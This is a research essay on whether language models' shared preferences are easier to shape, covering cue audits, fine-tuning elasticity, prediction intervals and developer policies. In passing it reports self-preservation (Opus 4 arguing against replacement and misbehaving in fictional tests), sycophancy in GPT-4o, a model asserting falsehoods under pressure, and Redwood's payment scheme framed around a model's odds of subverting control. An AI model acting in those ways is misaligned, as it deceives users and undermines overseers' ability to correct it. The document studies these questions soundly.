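| Changing the model's role in a prompt | Cook and colleagues | 10 | 5 | Large in some models, absent or reversed in others |
| Personas, dictator game | Cook and colleagues | 7 | 4 | Strong only in Gemma 3 |
| Control vectors, dictator game | Cook and colleagues | 4 shown | 4 | Yes |
| Control vectors, job search | Cook and colleagues | 2 shown | 2 | In Phi 4 but not Gemma 3 |
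| Fine-tuning towards a citizens' assembly | Mazeika and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Not tested |
| Open Character Training | Maiya and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for risk aversion | *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Character training for risk aversion | Dhoot and colleagues | 4 | 2 | Yes, but more strongly in Gemma on the original questions |
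| Steering with a preference vector | Gilg and colleagues | 2 | 2 | In Gemma but not Qwen |

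## Does agreement between models make their preferences easier to shape?

Agreement between models is poor evidence of how hard a shared preference is to change. Models that make the same choice can react in opposite ways to the same prompt. The expected effect of shaping also depends on why the models share the preference. Pretraining may keep producing it, developers may have made similar decisions, or the models may handle a test in the same way.

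### The optimistic argument

The case for optimism has three steps:

1. Models from different developers share a preference.
2. What researchers learn about shaping it in one model therefore applies to the others.
3. Effort spent on shaping therefore accumulates, instead of starting again with each model.

Models do share some preferences, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. If later models inherit preferences from earlier ones, the benefits of shaping could also accumulate and last within one model family, even if the method worked in no other. Forethought argues that the behaviour developers aim for today will strongly influence later models, even though developers present those aims as provisional. OpenAI writes its specification to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

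The inference in step 2 is weak. Models that share a preference have baseline consistency, but a method for shaping that preference transfers only if the models respond to it in the same way, which is response consistency. Two models can make the same choice for different reasons. One might save the larger of two groups because it counts lives, while another does so because it refuses to weigh people by age and needs some other basis for choosing. A user who says they would rather save the young might sway the first model but make the second resist.

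### Same cue, opposite reactions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave the same cues to DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. In one task, the models chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers recorded each model's choices with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with that cue reversed to favour the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as the user saying which group they would prefer to save.

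A cue shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the original prompt. But 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. With reasoning turned off, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. A prompt developed on DeepSeek could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect on GPT-5.2.

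Across this task and two others, the strength of a model's original preference explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in how much more easily cues moved the model one way than the other. Strong preferences were not consistently harder to weaken. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them, but in the life-saving task they were easier to push further in the same direction. *CLASH* (2025), which uses high-stakes dilemmas, found a significant correlation between preference and steerability for the most common pairs of values, but not when it included nearly all pairs.

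Shaping usually means opposing a preference the model already has, and cues were least reliable in that case. In the life-saving task, 26.1% of significant effects backfired when the cue opposed the model's preference, compared with 13.1% when it supported it.

Models may resist a cue because they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. In their written reasoning, they often objected to cues as unfair or discriminatory, and training might not provoke the same reaction. But changing activations directly also has uneven effects, even though it gives the model no text to object to. In *PRISM* (2026), the same kind of intervention reduced unsafe actions by about 8 percentage points in Ministral 3 14B and 35 points in Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama figure ranged from 12 to 39 depending on which model judged the actions.

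### A default that training has to overcome

Agreement between models could also mean that their preferences are harder to shape. If a preference appears in every model despite differences in post-training, its cause may be something the models share, such as text from the public web. Developers would then have to train against that default in every new model, and it could return in situations their training didn't cover. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) found a hint of such a default in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was easier to steer towards common programming languages and libraries than towards rarer ones.

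Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how much worse the model fits each one after a little training on other data. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the post-training dataset, the model's fit to the post-training data worsens about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

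Their first experiment tested whether undoing training is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three successive copies of each model. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower when training later copies on earlier copies' answers in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, so this experiment is fairly weak evidence that models tend to return towards their pretrained state.

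The other main experiment tested how quickly models lose what they have learned. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more initial training scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed.

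Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. If both trends continued in much larger commercial models, new preferences would become harder to maintain as models grew.

### Later tests of elasticity

Later experiments support the finding that fine-tuning is easy to reverse, but they cast doubt on whether pretraining fully explains why. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B towards a behaviour and then away from it. The models quickly returned to roughly where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned misaligned behaviour also lost most of it after a few training steps on harmless data, so this rebound can help a developer remove a bad preference,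 even though it makes a good one harder to keep.

Huang and colleagues explain the rebound by the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version of their theory, applied to a one-word answer, the model's internal pull towards the wanted behaviour is proportional to:

(1 − S)N₋ − S × N₊

S is the probability that the model gives a wanted answer. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow its wanted and unwanted answers are. Each N is the sum of the squared probabilities of the words within its group, so it is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it uses ten words equally often.

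Suppose that S is 0.9 and both groups contain ten equally likely words. The pull is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.08, away from the wanted behaviour. If the model always uses the same word for its wanted answer, the pull is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.89, about 11 times as strong. New training data can also push in either direction.

Pretraining does not appear in this formula. A newly trained preference could therefore fade quickly even if the preference it replaced was not especially strong, so we cannot conclude from rebound alone that a shared preference is a deep default. The experiments also fit the prediction about narrowness. Models trained on safe answers written to a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training was unrelated to safety.

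Some effects of the earlier training also survived the reversal. Huang and colleagues compared copies of a model whose scores had returned to about the same level. The copies that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster, which elasticity doesn't explain. The effects of training accumulated in a sense, but only within one set of weights, so this does not show that a newly pretrained model would benefit.

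Both groups studied safety and sentiment in small models, mostly using supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues are unsure whether their theory holds at industrial scale. Kutasov and colleagues found that some of the effects of Anthropic's alignment training lasted through reinforcement learning, so later training doesn't always undo earlier training.

The choice of training data can also make a preference look harder to change than it is. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning established these positions early. Later training on two popular sets of preferred and rejected answers changed them much less, largely because the two answers in each pair usually took similar positions.

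When the researchers built pairs of responses that took opposite positions, DPO strongly reinforced a view the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only partway towards the opposing view. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the earlier model, barely moved the model in either direction. The existing preference made a difference, which is consistent with the pessimistic argument, but supervised fine-tuning had helped to create that preference only shortly before.

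### Agreement that reveals little about difficulty

Developers can also produce agreement by making similar choices. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and both became more neutral about immigration. Both became more supportive of it when fine-tuned on Alpaca instead. Two companies that trained on WildChat could therefore release models that agreed closely, even though either could have changed its model's position by choosing other data.

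Models may also agree because they react to the test in the same way, and Hung's results suggest that this can account for much of the agreement on a single test. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the same tasks, but the ratings changed when the models had to answer in a structured data format instead of ordinary text. Researchers who trained on one format could change the answers in several models without changing their behaviour elsewhere. Measuring the preference with a second test before and after training would reveal this.

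### When disagreement is good news

Comparing finished models can give researchers a clue about what would change a preference only if some of the models lack it. If that difference is more than noise, something in the models' development must have caused it.

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models how they would want their developers to modify them. Most favoured changes that would make them more aligned, even after adjusting for how positive each change sounded. After the same adjustment, Grok models leaned against such changes. These self-reports may only repeat answers the models learned in training. But if the difference is real, training a capable model does not automatically produce a preference for alignment, and comparing Grok's training with that of other models might show what does.

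Even when models' preferences differ, the cause may be hard to change. Christian and colleagues traced some of the differences between reward models to their base models, and changing a base model can require new pretraining. To find the cause, researchers need to follow a preference through training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

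### Four combinations of agreement and response

Baseline consistency and response consistency can combine in four ways. The observed examples in this table come from Cook and colleagues, who had models divide sums of money, and from Tice and colleagues, who gave the same post-training to models with different pretraining. The hypothetical examples use the life-saving task, in which GPT-5.2 often moved against a cue and DeepSeek almost never did.

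| | Similar response | Different response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar baseline | Observed: most models favour an equal split of money, and control vectors can shift choices towards a higher payoff. What to do: reuse the method, but check it on each new model and task. | Hypothetical: two models both save the larger group, but a plea to save the young sways one and makes the other resist. What to do: test the method on every model before relying on it. |
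| Different baseline | Observed: after pretraining, some models choose misaligned actions more often than others, and the same post-training makes the most misaligned ones less so. What to do: reuse the method, but adjust how much of it each model gets. | Hypothetical: one model tends to save the young and another the old, and a cue favouring the young moves them in opposite directions. What to do: develop a method for each model, and compare their training to find out why they differ. |

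A preference's cell depends on which models researchers compare and how they intervene. Two models that respond alike to a control vector may respond differently to fine-tuning. Apollo Research's October report, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), describes one possible reason. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models, and a model that acts on such reasoning could respond differently from one that does not.

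To find out which cell applies, researchers need to measure at least two models before and after the same intervention, and repeat the measurements without it to see how much the answers vary by chance. If the models respond alike, researchers should train them further on unrelated data to see whether the change lasts. A change that appears in every model but disappears during the next round of training would have to be made again after each round.

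## Why does use in a production model depend on consistency?

A developer that can test a shaping method on the model it is about to release does not need to know whether the method works on other models. Consistency across models matters most when nobody can run that test, or when the next model arrives before the test is finished. Outside researchers are usually in this position, and developers with fast release schedules sometimes are too.

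### From the experiment to the product

Researchers usually develop a shaping method on a model they can train themselves, which tends to be small, old or both. Mazeika and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster both used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. A company using either method now would apply it to a model with different pretraining and post-training.

Production models change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, released on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, dates Gemini 4 Argon to 30 September, Carbon to 10 November and Hydrogen to 12 November. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app after 49 days. But the pace is uneven. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026)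 noted that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared.

Software developers can often keep using a model long after the consumer app has switched to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active Claude models in early December 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. Research can take longer than a model stays available. Mazeika and colleagues posted a study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, before they presented the study at a conference that December. Anthropic has since retired all three Claude models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested in 2025, the last on 30 November 2026.

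By the time a method is ready, the model in use is often one the researchers never tried. Either the method still works on the new model, or someone has to adapt it and test it again. If that took two weeks per model, Google's four releases in seven weeks would have required eight weeks of work. Several teams could share the work, but they would have to repeat it for every release.

### Predicting the effect on a seventh model

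An average over several models does not show whether a method will work on the next one. Suppose researchers use the same six models to test two methods meant to stop an unwanted choice. This invented table shows how much each method reduces the frequency of that choice, in percentage points.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
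| Method A | 30 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 29 |
| Method B | 55 | 5 | 40 | −5 | 60 | 19 | 29 |

A prediction interval gives the range in which the result for one new model should fall. The formula is:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the average of the results, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of models. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.57 for a 95% interval based on six results. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for how much the new model may differ from the average, and 1/n accounts for error in estimating that average.

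For method A, s is 2.9 and the interval runs from about 21 to 37. For method B, s is 26.8 and the interval runs from about −45 to 103. No reduction can exceed 100 points, and a negative one means the model makes the unwanted choice more often, so the six results are of very little use for predicting what method B would do to a seventh model. On the same assumptions, method B has an 18% chance of making things worse. A developer that needed a reduction of at least 20 points would have a 98% chance of getting it from method A and a 62% chance from method B.

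Researchers could still report method B as a success, because the 95% confidence interval for its average effect, about 1 to 57 points, excludes zero. But that interval describes the average over many models, and a developer needs to know how the method will affect their own model.

These calculations assume that the effects follow a bell curve and that the new model is no more unusual than the six already tested. The second assumption is doubtful when the new model is larger or has a different design. The preference vector, for example, steered Gemma but not Qwen. Some of the spread between models may also be measurement error. If each figure compares 500 trials before the intervention with 500 after it, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. All six models might therefore respond identically to method A, but the spread for method B is too large for chance to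 explain.

### Six models from two families

Models in the same family often share training data and methods, and sometimes weights, so they may respond alike. Suppose the six models come from two families of three, and the method's effects have a within-family correlation of 0.8. This means that 80% of the variation in the effect lies between families and only 20% between members of the same family. With m models per family and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is:

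n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 6 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 2.3

Testing the six models therefore gives researchers about as much information about the average effect as testing 2.3 unrelated models would. Adding more models from the same two families would hardly help, since the effective number could never exceed 2/0.8, or 2.5. Testing one model from each of four unrelated families would give an effective number of 4.

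This problem could undermine even method A. If models 1 to 3 are one family and models 4 to 6 are another, the family averages are 30.3 and 27.7. With only two results, t rises to 12.7, and the 95% prediction interval for the average of a third family runs from about 0 to 58. The interval is this wide, even though the two averages are close, because two families are too few to show how much families usually differ.

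The real correlation will depend on the method. It may be low for some prompts, since changing the role greatly affected Llama 4 Scout's offers in the dictator game but not Llama 4 Maverick's. Few studies cover enough model families to estimate the correlation. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tested six models from two families, as in this example.

### When a developer can test its own model

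A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by adjusting a method on its own model and measuring the result. A company can also base policies on evidence about particular models. Two of Anthropic's policies, for example, respond to a model's preferences without trying to change them, so they require knowing what the model prefers but not how it reacts to training.

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) cites pre-release tests in which Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could, and showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when real users sought harmful content.

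Anthropic also limited the harm from being wrong about this preference. Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive user. It is told not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message. With so little at stake, Anthropic could act on fairly weak evidence. That matters because Hung's tests could not reliably show which models most strongly preferred to leave a distressing conversation. A general tendency also doesn't predict when a model will use the feature. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when the reporter tried to provoke it into ending the conversation.

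Even this decision relied on some consistency between versions. Anthropic describes tests of Opus 4 but gave the feature to Opus 4.1 as well. It retired the two models in June and August 2026, but the feature is still in use. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, Claude Mythos 5 wants to be able to end conversations with abusive users and has that ability. Extending the feature was reasonable because the aversion to harmful tasks has recurred in every recent version Anthropic has tested.

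Anthropic's November 2025 policy on retired models relies less on consistency because it involves asking each model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to interview every model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but not to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic introduced a version of each.

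Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes giving the model a newsletter and keeping it available to paying users. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for every model, partly because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

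Anthropic calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the answers may depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company. Hung ran a retirement interview based on the same policy, but it produced transcripts instead of scores, so it could not show whether interviews agree with other measures of preferences.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It can do this without measuring any model's preferences, but the promise may affect some models' behaviour more than others'. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement in ways models find less concerning will reduce the risk that they misbehave to avoid it. In fictional tests, Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. Models that care little about deletion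 would have less reason to change their behaviour in response to the promise, and in Mikaelson and colleagues' game, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to very different levels of deletion threat.

### Giving a model what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a method that depends much more on knowing the particular model. It argues that some unintended preferences would be easy to satisfy. For example, a model might prefer to get a high score from an automatic grader. If the developer gave it the score anyway, the model would have less reason to cheat or to resist human control.

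The developer first has to find out how much is enough:

1. Choose a task like those the model will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for when the developer catches the model undermining its control.
3. Choose a target fraction U, such as 0.99.
4. Find a cheap payment that makes the model indifferent between receiving it for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble offers a probability U of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
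5. Repeat this for other tasks, since the right payment may differ between, say, chatting and coding.

During deployment, the model receives the payment unless the developer catches it undermining human control. It may also receive a small bonus for good work.

Suppose the model assigns a utility of 0 to the neutral outcome, 1 to the best cheap outcome, and U to the payment. If the model cares only about cheap outcomes and believes with probability c that the developer will pay, it should cooperate as long as its chance of successful subversion is below c × U. If c is 0.9 and U is 0.99, the threshold is about 0.89.

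Now suppose the developer offers the same payment to a new version that values it at only 0.4. The threshold falls to 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, so a model that gave itself an even chance of success would no longer cooperate. The procedure might work on both versions, but the payment it produced for one would fail on the other. Redwood Research recommends recalibrating occasionally even for a single model. Trhlik and colleagues found large changes in exchange rates between contexts, which suggests that this would be necessary.

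Redwood considers the main barrier to be finding out what the model wants. When its author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts, it chose a guaranteed donation to charity over a gamble, but the author had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble, so the choice revealed nothing about the model's price. In the other, it rejected both options.

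The side effects could also differ between models. A satisfied model might put less effort into its work, and Redwood Research advises testing for this before wide deployment. It would be worse if 90% of a model's unintended motivation concerned rewards that are easy to provide and the other 10% concerned power, because satisfying the first kind would leave the desire for power as its main unintended motive. The same rewards could improve the work of a model that otherwise wanted only to help. Two models with the same easily satisfied preference might therefore need opposite treatment.

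### An update that passed its tests

Testing a method on the production model helps only if the tests measure what the method changes. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

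OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training. The company often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

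The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

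The effect of each change depended on the others, so testing them one at a time did not predict what they would do together. The same problem would apply to a shaping method from outside research. Even if it worked on six unmodified open-weight models, a developer would have to combine it with many other changes to its own model.

Consistency across models would not have prevented this failure. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the same reward could push other companies' models towards sycophancy too. A study of six model families might then find that user approval rose in all of them but miss that flattery did too. Training can also have consistent side effects, such as the greater impatience that followed Dhoot and colleagues' risk training. And a method that works on every model may still not be worth using, for example if it makes them all slower or less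 useful.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Users may also object when a new model lacks a preference they valued in the old one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other models from consumer ChatGPT accounts with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on.

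On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users had preferred the model's warmth and conversational style and had wanted more time to move creative work to another model. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

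OpenAI was trying to reproduce an old model's manner in a new one, which is harder if the methods that produced that manner do not work on the new model. Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI succeeded only partly, since "poetic" ranked far lower among GPT-5.1's traits than among GPT-4o's. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Users' habits give companies a reason to preserve behaviour between generations, as Forethought argues, but companies still need a method for doing so.

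### When consistency decides the matter

Consistency is essential for outside researchers who want to influence closed production models. They cannot change the weights of those models, and a developer might not let them test a method on an unreleased version. They can offer evidence from other models, but it is useful only if the effect carries over to the production model.

The same applies to methods meant for several developers, such as a shared training dataset or a technique that a regulator requires. An average reduction of 29 points would not help a company whose model became 5 points worse. Each company could test the method first, but a common requirement makes little sense if several companies would have to reject the method after testing it.

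Frequent model releases create the same difficulty inside a single company. If adapting and testing a method takes longer than the gap between releases, the company has to rely on results from earlier versions. If the method worked consistently across versions, the company could run a short check instead of repeating the development work.

If none of these conditions applies, an inconsistent method can be the better choice. Method B reduced the unwanted choice by 55 points in model 1 and 60 in model 5, far more than method A did in any model. The developer of either model could reasonably choose method B after checking its side effects, even though it worked badly on model 4.

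### A practical testing sequence

Outside researchers can complete this sequence as far as the test on a newer model. After that, they need the developer.

1. Before intervening, measure the preference with several instruments that differ in format, such as a forced choice and a points game. Decide in advance how large a change would count as success.

2. Apply the method to models from several families. Report the result for every model as well as the average, so that readers can calculate a prediction interval.

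3. Test realistic tasks in the contexts where people will use the model. Check for unintended changes too, including in the quality of its work and its compliance with harmful requests.

4. Try the finished method on a newer model that played no part in its development. Write down the expected range first. Method A predicts a reduction of 21 to 37 points, so a result of 10 would count against it. Method B's range is so wide that almost any result would fit, and one success would therefore prove little.

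5. Release the changed model in stages. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. If sycophantic replies rose from 5% to 6%, a developer would need to rate about 8,100 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even a small release can provide that many, but someone has to rate them for sycophancy.

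6. Monitor the model after release and keep the previous version ready. The developer should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback. Profiling the values that a model expresses before and after release, as Anthropic has suggested, could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

7. Repeat the tests for every new version, including minor ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 found its welfare broadly similar to that of earlier models, but the model was less honest under pressure. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Sometimes the test itself has to change. Claude models since Opus 4.7 reject any temperature setting except the default, so a researcher who tested an older model at zero cannot run the same test on a new one. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring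 a public model, which leaves researchers about two months to run a revised test on both.
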